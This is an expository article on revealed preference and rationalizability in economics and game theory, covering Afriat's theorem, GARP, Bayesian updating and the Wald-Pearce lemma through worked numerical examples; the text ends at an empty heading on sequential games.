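# Testing whether observed choices over time could be rational: revealed preference, rationalizability and the limits of finite data

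## What the analyst sees and what has to be guessed

In revealed preference theory, an observer starts from a record of a person's choices and asks which wants and beliefs, if any, would have led a rational person to make them. Economists more often work in the other direction, from what a person wants and believes to what she will do. Paul Samuelson began the subject in 1938 with consumers' purchases, and economists have since extended it to people who choose under uncertainty and keep learning between choices. This extension makes the analysis much harder, because the observer rarely knows what people have learned.

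The night before a long walk, someone packs an umbrella. Over breakfast she hears a forecast of dry weather, so she takes the umbrella out and leaves without it. An observer who saw her choices but did not know about the forecast might conclude that she cannot make up her mind. Economists call the observer the analyst and the person whose choices are on record the agent.

### The umbrella in numbers

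Numbers for such a walk come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Rain has probability 0.6, and the outcomes are worth the following to the walker:

| | rain | no rain |
|---|---|---|
| take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

The weather is the state, the fact that she is uncertain about and that affects her payoff. The entries in the table are utilities, numbers for how much she prefers one outcome to another. Her probabilities before any news arrives, 0.6 and 0.4, are her prior. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. It is 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so she packs it, at least if she treats the evening's odds as final.

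The gaps between the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second table in which the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry and unencumbered 8. The ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. An analyst who believed the second table could explain the morning's choice but not why she had packed the umbrella.

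A signal is any piece of news whose probability depends on the state, and an information structure is the rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. Suppose the forecaster announces "dry" on one rainy day in six and on three dry days in four. Out of 100 days like this one, 60 are rainy and 40 are dry, so the forecaster announces "dry" on 10 rainy days and 30 dry ones. After hearing "dry", the agent should put the chance of rain at 10 in 40, or 25 per cent. This revised probability is her posterior. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and taking it is worth 5, so she leaves it.

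Bayes' rule is the same count written in symbols. If p(ω) is the prior probability of state ω and π(s|ω) the probability of signal s in that state, the posterior after s is

q(ω|s) = π(s|ω) p(ω) / P(s),

where P(s) is the overall probability of the signal, the sum of π(s|ω) p(ω) over all the states.

### Posteriors average out to the prior

The forecaster announces "rain" on the other 60 days, 50 of them rainy, so that announcement would have given her a posterior of 50 in 60, about 83 per cent. Before hearing the forecast, then, she faced a 40 per cent chance of ending at 25 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of ending at 83. Weighted by those chances, the two posteriors average 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, her prior. The same is true for any prior and any set of signals. Multiplying Bayes' rule through by P(s) and adding up over the signals gives p(ω) times the sum of π(s|ω) on the right-hand side,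 and that sum is one because some signal must arrive in every state. A Bayesian can therefore expect her belief to change, but the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a distribution of posteriors "Bayes plausible" when it averages to the prior, and they prove that for any such distribution there is a signal that produces it. Their example is a judge who thinks 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation can be designed to leave her certain of innocence in 40 per cent of cases and 50 per cent sure of guilt in the other 60 per cent, which averages to her prior (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). She then convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows that 70 per cent of all defendants are innocent. An analyst who saw only the conviction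 rate would probably suspect her, wrongly, of bias.

As news keeps coming, a rational observer's belief today always equals her expectation of her belief tomorrow. Mathematicians call such a sequence of beliefs a martingale. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates this with someone who watches two fair coins land in turn and tracks the chance that both come up heads. If the first lands heads and the second tails, a rational observer's belief must go from 25 per cent to 50 and then to 0, however erratic that looks.

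The sum of the squares of all her changes in belief also provides a test. For a Bayesian who ends up certain of the answer, the expected total is p(1 − p), where p is her starting probability, whatever the signals were. In the coin example this is 3/16, and the four possible sequences of heads and tails give totals of 5/16, 5/16, 1/16 and 1/16, which average 3/16. If she starts at one half, the expected total is 1/4. Since the total is never negative, the chance that it exceeds 5 is then at most one in twenty. An analyst could therefore call someone whose beliefs moved that much irrational without knowing what she had heard.

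This is hard to apply to the walker for two reasons. The analyst sees her choices but not her beliefs, and the average has to use the probabilities she assigns to the signals, which may differ from how often they occur. Suppose the forecaster announces "dry" on 80 per cent of days, more often than she expects. Each of her updates still follows Bayes' rule, but the posteriors an analyst collects over many mornings average about 37 per cent rather than 60. Molavi (2021) makes the general point in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* that requiring observed posteriors to average to the prior assumes, beyond Bayes' rule, that people are right about how often each signal occurs.

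### Every test is a test of a bundle

Suppose the analyst later learns that the forecast was for rain and that the agent still left the umbrella behind. On the figures above, leaving it had an expected utility of about 1.7 and taking it 5, so the analyst would have predicted taking it. The prediction depends on the table of utilities, the prior, the forecaster's error rates, the absence of any other news, and an agent who updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best action. At least one of these assumptions must be false, but the observation doesn't show which.

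Changing only her prior cannot explain her choices. With that table, she would have packed the umbrella only if she thought rain at least as likely as not, and a forecast of rain can only have made it seem likelier. Other changes to the model can explain them. She may have looked out of the window at a clear sky, or learned to expect the opposite of what this forecaster says. She may also enjoy rain. If "wet" has a utility of 10 and "dry and unencumbered" 0, and she starts out thinking there is a 40 per cent chance of rain, she packs in the evening and unpacks on hearing the forecast. Or she may have been careless, in which case the theory of rational choice is false of her that morning.

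Laboratory experiments do not remove the problem, even though the experimenter can announce the prior and the error rates. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that lab data test the theory together with the subjects' own conjectures about how the experiment works. A subject who doubts the instructions may update perfectly, but on a different problem from the one described. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) includes a standard result about agents who are dynamically consistent, which roughly means that after each signal they still want to carry out the plan they preferred beforehand. Any such agent is Bayesian under some subjective view of how the signals arise, though her updating may look badly wrong when measured against the true error rates.

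One response is to decide in advance which parts of the bundle to hold fixed. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, whose theorems much of the later argument relies on, De Oliveira and Lamba (2025) fix the utilities and place no restrictions on the information. Their analyst knows the agent's utility from every sequence of actions in every state and sees the sequence she took, but doesn't know her prior or her signals. The sequence can be rationalized if there is some prior and some sequential information structure, one that sends a signal before every choice, under which an optimal plan leads to that sequence with positive probability, however small. The prior matters only if it gives some state probability zero, because no signal can raise that probability. Otherwise, the signal the agent gets before she first acts can move her to any belief with positive probability.

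### Two meanings of "rationalize"

In this usage, a data set can be rationalized if some model of the stated kind would produce it through optimal choice. Many authors call such data "rationalizable". *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), for instance, applies the word to an experimental subject's fifty choices at different prices when some continuous and increasing utility function fits them all, and *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) applies it to data sets of choices by agents who learn together.

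Game theorists use "rationalizable" in a different sense. Since a 1984 paper by David Pearce, they have applied the word to strategies that survive repeated elimination. The first round removes every strategy that is never a best response, meaning that it is not optimal under any belief about what the other players will do. The same step is then repeated on the smaller game that remains until no more strategies can be removed. The surviving strategies are called Pearce-rationalizable here.

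A choice that an analyst can rationalize may still be ruled out by Pearce's procedure. Suppose a café next to a theatre earns 5 by opening on Sunday if the theatre puts on a matinee, loses 1 by opening if it doesn't, and earns 0 by staying closed. The theatre loses money on every matinee, whatever the café does. An analyst who sees the café open on Sunday and allows its owner any belief can rationalize the choice, since a one-in-six chance of a matinee is enough. Pearce's procedure eliminates the matinee first, and then opening, which is never a best response without a matinee. The procedure is stricter because it allows only beliefs that make sense given what the other player would want to do.

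### What the record contains

How much an analyst can refute depends on the kind of record. Four kinds matter in what follows.

- Purchases at known prices. On each of finitely many occasions the analyst sees the prices and the bundle of goods that the agent bought. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, notes that such data usually come with the assumption that she spent her whole budget.
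- One sequence of actions by one agent, such as packing the umbrella and then unpacking it.
- Frequencies of actions. Over 100 mornings the agent leaves the umbrella at home on 40.
- Frequencies of actions together with states. Of those 40 mornings, 10 were rainy and 30 dry.

The analyst needs the weather column to judge whether the choices could be optimal. The agent with the forecaster would also leave the umbrella on 40 mornings in 100, so the frequency alone doesn't rule out optimal behaviour. But if all 40 mornings had been rainy, her total utility would be 300. Always taking the umbrella, which needs no information, would have brought her 500, so no forecast could have made her behaviour optimal.

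The empirical content of a theory is the set of possible observations it rules out. (Echenique uses the term for the data sets a theory allows.) Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, show that this content depends on what the analyst can record. A record of choices can show that a person found one option at least as good as another, but it cannot show that she did not.

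### An agent who does not care

This gap in the record matters because the agent could be indifferent among all outcomes. Suppose every outcome is worth 7 to her. Then every action has an expected utility of 7 under every belief, so every action is optimal, and she may pack, unpack, buy anything at any price and reverse herself daily and still be perfectly rational. To refute this hypothesis, the analyst would need to know that she strictly preferred one thing to another, which can never be inferred from a choice alone. If utility can be anything at all, every conceivable record can be rationalized and the theory has no empirical content.

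The umbrella example has a milder form of the same problem. If the agent knew that a forecast was coming and that unpacking would take no effort, both of her options that evening were equally good, so the analyst can infer nothing from her choice to pack.

The analyst must assume something about preferences before looking at the data. When the data are actions, de Oliveira and Lamba take the payoffs as known, perhaps up to a parameter such as the agent's impatience. Suppose that, in any weather, a poncho is worth 3 and an umbrella is worth 5. Assuming only that the agent maximises some expected utility does not rule out her wearing the poncho, and neither does assuming only these payoffs. Assuming both does, because the umbrella is better whatever she believes about the weather. Chambers and colleagues prove that joint hypotheses can rule out more than their parts do separately. For a single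 decision, a lemma that goes back to Abraham Wald and Pearce characterises exactly which actions are not optimal under any belief.

With purchases, the analyst can assume much less. The usual assumption is local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the agent likes better. Suppose she spent 20 on one bundle when another would have cost 15. If the cheaper one had been just as good, some bundle very near it would have been better still and would also have cost less than 20, so she would not have chosen her best affordable bundle. She must therefore strictly prefer what she bought. Using strict comparisons like this one, Afriat's theorem can show that a finite list of purchases is not rationalizable.

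## 1938 to 1982: what a finite list of purchases can refute

On Monday rice costs 1 a kilo and beans cost 2, and a shopper buys one kilo of rice and two of beans. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two kilos of rice and one of beans. With rice written first, she chose the bundle (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1). She spent 5 each day, and each day the other day's bundle would have cost 4.

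If she is locally non-satiated, Monday's purchase means that she strictly prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1), and Tuesday's means the opposite, so no single utility function can fit both. If she had instead bought (2, 1) on Monday and (1, 2) on Tuesday, she would have spent 4 each day, and the other bundle would have cost 5. Those data would pass the test, because neither choice would reveal how she ranks the two bundles.

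A person directly reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y if she buys x when y costs no more, and the preference is strict if y costs less. In symbols, buying x_t at prices p_t reveals a preference for x_t over y if p_t·x_t ≥ p_t·y, and a strict preference if p_t·x_t > p_t·y, where p·x is the cost of x at prices p. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (1938) rules out pairs of purchases that reveal opposite preferences, such as Monday's and Tuesday's.

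### Longer cycles

Comparing purchases two at a time can miss a contradiction. Add oats as a third good, and suppose the shopper buys a single kilo on each of three days:

- at prices (2, 1, 3) she buys rice, although beans are cheaper;
- at prices (3, 2, 1) she buys beans, although oats are cheaper;
- at prices (1, 3, 2) she buys oats, although rice is cheaper.

No two of these purchases conflict. When she bought beans, for instance, rice cost more, so she did not reverse her earlier choice of rice over beans. But together they imply that she prefers rice to beans, beans to oats and oats to rice. If she reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z, she indirectly reveals a preference for x over z, and the same holds for longer chains.

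According to Peters and Wakker (1996), Samuelson had shown that the weak axiom was necessary for rational demand, but whether it was also sufficient was an open question, which Jean Ville took up in 1946 and Hendrik Houthakker in 1950. Houthakker's strong axiom forbids cycles of every length. With only two goods, though, any cycle already contains a conflict between two purchases. *Transitivity of preferences* traces this result to a 1958 paper by Rose. An experimenter who offers subjects two goods therefore cannot test whether their preferences are transitive, that is, whether someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

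Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the analyst knows the shopper's whole demand function, which gives what she would buy at every price and income. In 1966 Marcel Richter allowed choices from any collection of sets, not only budgets, but he assumed that the analyst knows every option the agent finds acceptable in each set. He could therefore treat an available option that she leaves out as strictly worse than the ones she accepts. His congruence axiom forbids a chain of choices that leads from x back to x if one step in it is strict in this sense. He proved that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some complete and transitive preference produces them. No ordinary record of choices can refute the claim that an agent is indifferent among all outcomes, but in Richter's setting such an agent would have to accept every option in every set.

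### Afriat's theorem

Real purchase records usually cover a limited number of occasions, with one bundle for each. Sydney Afriat worked out how to analyze such a list, first in a Yale discussion paper, *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), and then in a journal article in 1967. His condition is slightly weaker than Houthakker's because it allows ties. Economists now call it the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. It requires that if a person directly or indirectly reveals a preference for x over y, she never buys y when x costs less. GARP allows a cycle in which each bundle cost the same as the next when she bought it, since she may be indifferent among them.

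Afriat's theorem is that the following four conditions are equivalent for any finite list of prices and bundles:

- Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes the data, meaning that each bundle bought is at least as good as every other bundle she could have afforded.
- The data satisfy GARP.
- There is a number U_t and a positive number λ_t for each purchase t, such that U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of purchases s and t.
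- Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the data.

In *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain the economic meaning of the numbers in the inequalities. U_t is the utility of the bundle she bought on occasion t, and λ_t is the extra utility she would have got from one more unit of money. A bundle that would have cost 3 units more on that occasion can therefore give her at most 3λ_t more utility, because utility is concave and each extra unit of spending adds no more utility than the one before.

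Monday's and Tuesday's purchases cannot satisfy these inequalities. Monday's purchases give U_2 ≤ U_1 − λ_1, and Tuesday's give U_1 ≤ U_2 − λ_2. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −λ_1 − λ_2, which is impossible because both λs are positive. The utilities also cancel when the inequalities around a longer cycle are added, and *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) uses this to derive conditions that involve only the λs.

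### Building the utility function

The hard step in the proof is to show that the inequalities have a solution whenever the data satisfy GARP. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) does this by starting with the bundles that nothing else beats and working down. The method is easy to follow on a three-purchase example from *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016). The table gives the cost of each bundle at each set of prices, with the cost of the purchased bundle in bold.

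| prices | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | **6** | 6 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 10 | **8** | 6 |
| (2, 1) | 9 | 6 | **5** |

She reveals that (4, 1) is at least as good as (2, 2), which cost the same, and that both are better than (2, 1).

1. Give the top bundle, (4, 1), a utility of 0 and a λ of 1.
2. At the first prices (2, 2) costs the same as (4, 1), so its utility can be at most 0. Set it to 0, with a λ of 1.
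3. The bundle (2, 1) costs 2 less than the bought bundle at both the first and the second prices, so its utility can be at most −2. Set it to −2.
4. Choose a λ for (2, 1) that is large enough for the better bundles. At its own prices (2, 2) costs only 1 more and is worth 2 more, so λ must be at least 2. Set it to 2.

GARP ensures that step 4 never fails. It could fail only if she bought a worse bundle when a better one cost no more, which would have revealed a preference for the worse one.

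Each purchase now gives a formula for the utility of any bundle x = (a, b), which is U_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t). The three formulas are a + 2b − 6, 2a + 2b − 8 and 4a + 2b − 12, and the utility of (a, b) is the smallest of the three values. This function rationalizes the data. Any bundle she could have afforded on occasion t costs no more than x_t, so the formula for that occasion gives it at most U_t, and its utility is no higher than that. The bundle she bought has a utility of exactly U_t, because the formula for that occasion gives it U_t and, by the inequalities, no other formula gives it less.

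The solution is not unique. Polisson and Renou solve the same inequalities with utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 0 and λs of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The shopper's purchases fit both solutions, but she strictly prefers (4, 1) to (2, 2) under theirs and is indifferent between the two bundles under the first.

Erwin Diewert gave a clearer proof of the theorem in 1973. Hal Varian made it a practical tool in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), where he showed how to test purchase data, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a formula for utility. He also named GARP and gave a fast way to check it, using an existing algorithm that finds all the chains in a set of links.

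The rice and beans example shows how such a forecast works. In the data that passed, she bought (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1). Suppose both goods now cost 1 and she has 3 to spend. Both earlier bundles now cost 3, so she reveals whatever she buys to be at least as good as either. If she bought 2.5 kilos of rice and 0.5 of beans, she would contradict Monday's choice, because that bundle would have cost 3.5 on Monday, when she spent 4 on (2, 1). Any purchase with more than two kilos of rice fails for the same reason, and so does any with more than two kilos of beans. So if her tastes have not changed, she will buy between one and two kilos of each.

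### What no list of purchases can refute

A single purchase always passes, because a bundle can't cost less than itself. If a shopper bought a bundle at prices p, a person whose utility from any bundle equals its cost at those prices could have bought it too.

Purchases from budgets that do not cross cannot refute rationality either. If prices stay the same and the shopper's income rises, she could have bought the old bundle with her new income but not the new bundle with her old income. The later purchase is therefore always revealed preferred to the earlier one, so no cycle can form. Even when budgets cross, a shopper who picks at random may pass the test, and economists have since measured how often this happens.

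Surprisingly, a list of purchases can fail to reveal that a shopper's utility is not concave. Suppose one shopper's utility from a kilos of rice and b kilos of beans is a² + b², which is not concave, and another's is a + b, which is. The first dislikes variety and would rather have four kilos of rice, or four of beans, than two of each. Yet when prices differ, both shoppers spend all their money on the cheaper good. At equal prices the first buys only one good, and the second might do the same, because she is indifferent among all the bundles that use up her budget. Any list of purchases by the first shopper could therefore also have come from the second.

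Samuelson had noticed the problem by 1950. Polisson and Renou quote his remark that the points where an indifference curve bends the wrong way are "shrouded in eternal darkness", since no one facing fixed market prices would choose them. They attribute the equivalence largely to the freedom to relabel utilities. In their example, utilities of 3, 1 and 0 rank the bundles correctly, but they would require the λ for (2, 2) to be both at least 1 and at most 1/2. Because only the order matters, the analyst can replace them with 3/4, 1/2 and 0, which work. An expected-utility maximiser's utilities allow much less relabelling, so an analyst can refute concavity in some choices under risk.

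The gap also depends on what the analyst sees. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) trace it to the agent picking only one option when another might have been just as good. If the two shoppers had to list every bundle they found acceptable at equal prices, as in Richter's framework, only the second would list the mixed bundles.

Straight budget lines matter as well. Suppose a shop sells only hampers. One day the choice is between (4, 0) and (2.5, 2.5), and another day between (0, 4) and (2.5, 2.5). The shopper who dislikes variety takes the one-sided hamper both times, because 4² is more than 2.5² + 2.5². A shopper with an increasing, concave utility could not make both choices, because she would find (2, 2), the average of the two one-sided hampers, at least as good as the worse of them, and (2.5, 2.5) better still.

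Even with ordinary prices, purchases can refute some other assumptions about the shape of utility. Suppose someone buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 2) and again at prices (2, 1). Her choices satisfy GARP. But a smooth utility function would give her a single rate at which she was just willing to swap rice for beans at (2, 2), and that rate would have to equal both price ratios, 1/2 and 2. As Dziewulski and colleagues explain, any utility function that fits such data must have a kink at the repeated bundle.

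### What the test takes for granted

GARP is a test of rationality only if the shopper can buy goods in any quantity. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper who can buy only whole units. At prices (3, 2) she buys one unit of the first good, and at (2, 3) one unit of the second. She buys the more expensive good both times, which violates GARP. But she may care only about the number of units, and with 3 to spend she could not have bought more than one, so the money saved by choosing the cheaper good would have been useless to her. If she could have spent the leftover money on some divisible good, even one missing from the record, her choices would again be irrational.

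A record that leaves out some goods causes a more serious problem. An analyst who has only grocery data must assume that the shopper's ranking of grocery baskets does not depend on what else she owns, a property economists call weak separability. If she buys a coffee machine between two shopping trips, she may fail the test on groceries even though her choices make sense. Many records also cover households rather than individuals. Economists have often rejected the hypothesis that a household behaves like one person, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe models in which its members have different tastes and bargain with each other.

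The most important assumption is that the shopper's tastes stay the same. If her utility function could change with every purchase, any list of purchases would pass the test, because some utility function can explain any single purchase.

Learning can have the same effect even if her tastes never change. In the example of the two contradictory purchases, suppose that one food is more nourishing but the shopper is not sure which. A kilo of the better food is worth 5 to her and a kilo of the other is worth 1. On Monday she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that beans are better, so the expected utility of a kilo is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4 for beans and 2 for rice. Those values are in the same ratio as Monday's prices, so (1, 2) is as good as anything else she can afford. That evening she reads an article and lowers the chance to 25 per cent. A kilo of rice is now worth 4 and a kilo of beans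 2, which matches the ratio of Tuesday's prices, so (2, 1) is as good as anything else she can afford that day.

An analyst using Afriat's test can call these purchases irrational only by assuming that the buyer saw no such article. De Oliveira and Lamba's test of a sequence of actions doesn't need that assumption, but the analyst must know the agent's utilities.

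## 1949 to 1984: choices that no belief can support

An analyst who knows the agent's utilities but not her beliefs can still show that some choices are irrational. Suppose she has three actions, whose utilities depend on which of two states is the true one:

| | state 1 | state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

She chooses C. No belief about the states makes this a best response, even though A and B can each leave her with nothing. If she thinks state 1 has probability p, the expected utility of A is 4p and that of B is 4(1 − p). These add up to 4, so one of them is always at least 2, while C is worth only 1.

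The analyst can also reject C without mentioning beliefs. Tossing a fair coin and taking A on heads and B on tails would give an expected utility of 2 in either state, which is more than C gives. C is therefore strictly dominated, which means that a single other action or lottery over actions gives higher expected utility in every state. Here only a lottery dominates C, because A gives less than C in state 2 and B gives less than C in state 1.

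If C paid 3 in both states, it would be optimal for anyone who put the probability of state 1 between 1/4 and 3/4. No lottery over A and B would dominate it, since any that pays more than 3 in state 1 must pay less than 1 in state 2. If C paid less than 2, no belief would make it optimal, and a lottery over A and B would dominate it. At exactly 2, C is optimal only for someone who thinks the states equally likely, and she is then indifferent among all three actions.

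### The Wald-Pearce lemma

When there are finitely many actions and states, an action is not a best response to any belief exactly when it is strictly dominated. Battigalli (2025) calls this the Wald-Pearce lemma in *Justifiability and Dominance*.

Abraham Wald studied how a statistician should choose a procedure for analysing data when the true state is unknown. His *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) showed that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not optimal under some prior, there is one that is and that does at least as well in every state. Game theorists usually cite a later version, in his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949). David Pearce brought the result into game theory in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984), citing the statisticians. Battigalli jokes that Pearce discovered it "for the last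 time", meaning that it has been well known since.

One half of the proof is short. If a lottery gives more utility than C in every state, it has a higher expected utility than C under any belief. That expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the actions in the lottery, so at least one of those actions must be better than C under that belief.

The other half is harder. If C is never a best response, then for every belief there is a better action. The analyst needs one lottery that is better under every belief, and in general such a step is not valid. Every lock may have a key that opens it, and yet no single key may open every lock. Lotteries make the step possible:

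1. For any lottery α and belief μ, let D(α, μ) be the expected utility of the lottery minus that of C.
2. Under every belief, some lottery makes D positive. This includes the belief that is least favourable to leaving C, so min over μ of max over α of D(α, μ) is positive.
3. D is linear in the probabilities of the lottery and also in those of the belief. The minimax theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann therefore applies, and it allows the minimum and maximum to change places: max over α of min over μ of D(α, μ) is the same positive number.
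4. So there is one lottery for which D is positive under every belief. Being certain of a state is one possible belief, so this lottery pays more than C in each state.

In the example, an agent with belief p expects to gain 4p − 1 by switching from C to A, or 4(1 − p) − 1 by switching to B. The larger of these gains is smallest when p is 1/2, where it equals 1. A lottery that gives A with probability q and B otherwise gains 4q − 1 over C in state 1 and 4(1 − q) − 1 in state 2. The smaller of these gains is largest when q is 1/2, where it also equals 1. Without lotteries these two values would differ, because A and B each do worse than C in one of the states.

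The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* gives a version of the proof in which the agent plays an imaginary game. She picks a lottery, and an opponent picks the state to minimize her gain over C. Her equilibrium lottery is the one that dominates C.

A rational agent never needs to toss the coin, because under any belief either A or B is at least as good as the lottery. The analyst uses the lottery to show that C was not optimal, whatever the agent believed. De Oliveira and Lamba's theorem extends this argument to sequences of actions, and it reduces to the lemma when the agent chooses only once.

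The lemma requires strict dominance. Suppose a fourth action pays 4 in state 1 and −1 in state 2. A weakly dominates it, because A pays the same in state 1 and more in state 2, yet the fourth action is optimal for someone who is certain of state 1. To rule it out, the analyst must also assume that the agent gives every state a positive probability.

### Why risk aversion makes choices harder to rule out

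The utilities in the table already include the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose instead that the numbers are amounts of money. If her utility is the amount itself, C is still never a best response. If her utility is the square root of the amount, A and B each give a utility of 2 in their good states and C always gives 1, so C is optimal when she thinks the states are equally likely. If her utility is the fourth root, A and B give about 1.41 in their good states, and C is optimal whenever p is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

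Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, proved in general that as an agent becomes more risk averse, the set of actions that are optimal under some belief can grow but never shrink. This follows from the lemma. A more risk-averse agent's utilities are a concave function of the less risk-averse agent's. Suppose some lottery dominates C for the more risk-averse agent. The average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average, so the same lottery must also have a higher expected utility than C in every state for the less risk-averse agent. So if the analyst can rule out an action for the more risk-averse agent, the analyst can also rule it out for the less risk-averse one.

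Risky actions don't drop out as risk aversion rises, because A remains optimal for someone who is certain of state 1, however much she dislikes risk. Fewer beliefs support A, though. With the fourth-root utility she must put the probability of state 1 at 0.71 or more, where 0.5 was enough before. The result therefore depends on allowing the agent to hold any belief. If the analyst knew that she gave neither state more than a 70 per cent chance, A would be worth at most 0.7 × 1.41, or 0.99, under the same utility. C is worth 1, so A and B would both be ruled out.

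An analyst who knows only the amounts of money cannot rule out C. Even if C paid 0.01 in both states, someone whose utility was the tenth root of the amount could choose it.

Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, independently proved the corresponding result for games. The set of Pearce-rationalizable strategies grows as players become more risk averse. De Oliveira and Lamba later extended the one-person result to sequences of choices.

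Battigalli and colleagues also prove a version for people who dislike not knowing the probabilities (ambiguity aversion). It holds in a model that weighs the possible probabilities smoothly, but it can fail for someone who judges each action by the worst case she thinks possible. In their example, four actions pay (1, 0), (0, 1), (1/3, 1/3) and (2/7, 6/7) in the two states. An expected-utility maximiser who thinks the states equally likely chooses the last, which is worth 4/7. Someone who looks at the worst case never chooses it, because if she thinks both states possible, she prefers a sure 1/3 to an action that might pay only 2/7, and if she thinks only one state possible, she takes the action that pays 1 in that state.

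### When the uncertainty is about another person

In a game, the other players' choices replace the state. The lemma still applies to each player, but each player can also reason about what the others want. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984) worked out the consequences independently. Bernheim assumes that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events, and that everyone maximises expected utility. He also assumes that this second fact is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

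Suppose Ann has the actions A, B and C from the first table, and the state is now whether Bob goes left or right. Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Bob's.

| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays B | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Ann plays C | 1, 0 | 1, 5 |

1. An even lottery over A and B dominates C for Ann, so remove C.
2. Bob would go right only if he thought there was at least a one-in-six chance of C. With C gone, left pays him 1 and right pays 0, so remove right.
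3. With right gone, A pays Ann 4 and B pays 0, so remove B.

Only A and left survive, so they are the only Pearce-rationalizable strategies. Removing C requires only that Ann is rational. Removing right requires that Bob is rational and believes that Ann is. Removing B requires that Ann believes both of these things about Bob. Larger games can require more levels of beliefs about beliefs, and common belief in rationality covers every level.

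Tests of one person's choices use the lemma but not the repeated removal. Something like the weather has no payoffs, so payoffs cannot rule out any of its states, and the person may hold any belief about it.

Players may not need such long chains of reasoning. Bernheim considers players who each respond to what the other did last, and shows that in a finite game they end up using only strategies that survive his procedure. If Ann starts at C and Bob at right, Ann switches to B while Bob stays at right. Bob then switches to left, Ann responds by switching to A, and neither changes again.

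### Beliefs about several opponents

With three or more players, the result depends on whether a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. In an example from Brandenburger and Dekel's *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (1987), the first player chooses up or down and the second chooses left or right. The third can bet on up or on down, and a correct bet pays 1. He can also bet that the other two will match (up with left, or down with right), which pays 0.7 if they do.

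If the third player is sure that the first two will match but thinks up and down equally likely, the bet on a match is worth 0.7 and the other two bets are worth 0.5 each. If he must treat their choices as independent, the bet on a match is never optimal. Let u be the probability he gives to up. The chance of a match is then a weighted average of u and 1 − u, so it is no more than the larger of the two, and betting on the likelier of up and down is always better. Once the bet on a match is ruled out, up is always better than down for the first player and left is always better than right for the second, so the third bets on up and wins.

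Bernheim and Pearce assumed that players treat their opponents' choices as independent. Bernheim argued that correlation makes no sense when players choose separately and cannot affect each other. Brandenburger and Dekel think that independence suits players in separate laboratory rooms, and that correlation is more natural when players may have seen the same outside events. The lemma fits correlated beliefs, because its states would then be the opponents' combined choices. Chen and Micali (2013) note that if players may hold such beliefs, the surviving strategies are exactly those left by repeatedly removing strictly dominated ones. If players must treat their opponents as independent, fewer strategies may survive.

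### How much survives

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. Every strategy that is part of an equilibrium survives the procedure, but often so do many others. In one of Bernheim's games, two players have four options each, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose their second. But the first player's option one is best if the second player chooses three, and the second player's three is best if the first chooses three. The first player's three is best if the second chooses one, and the second player's one is best if the first chooses one. Each of these choices is a best response to another, so options one and three survive for both players. If both players use only these options and are equally good at guessing, each earns 3.5 on average, compared with 3 in the equilibrium.

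Bernheim admits that this is a severe problem for anyone who wants predictions. He shows that, under some smoothness conditions, any game with more than one equilibrium has infinitely many surviving strategies when players choose from a continuous range, such as a price. He also describes a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which two people each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1, but every number survives, because 5 is a best response to 6, 6 is a best response to 7, and so on.

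### Games with moves in sequence

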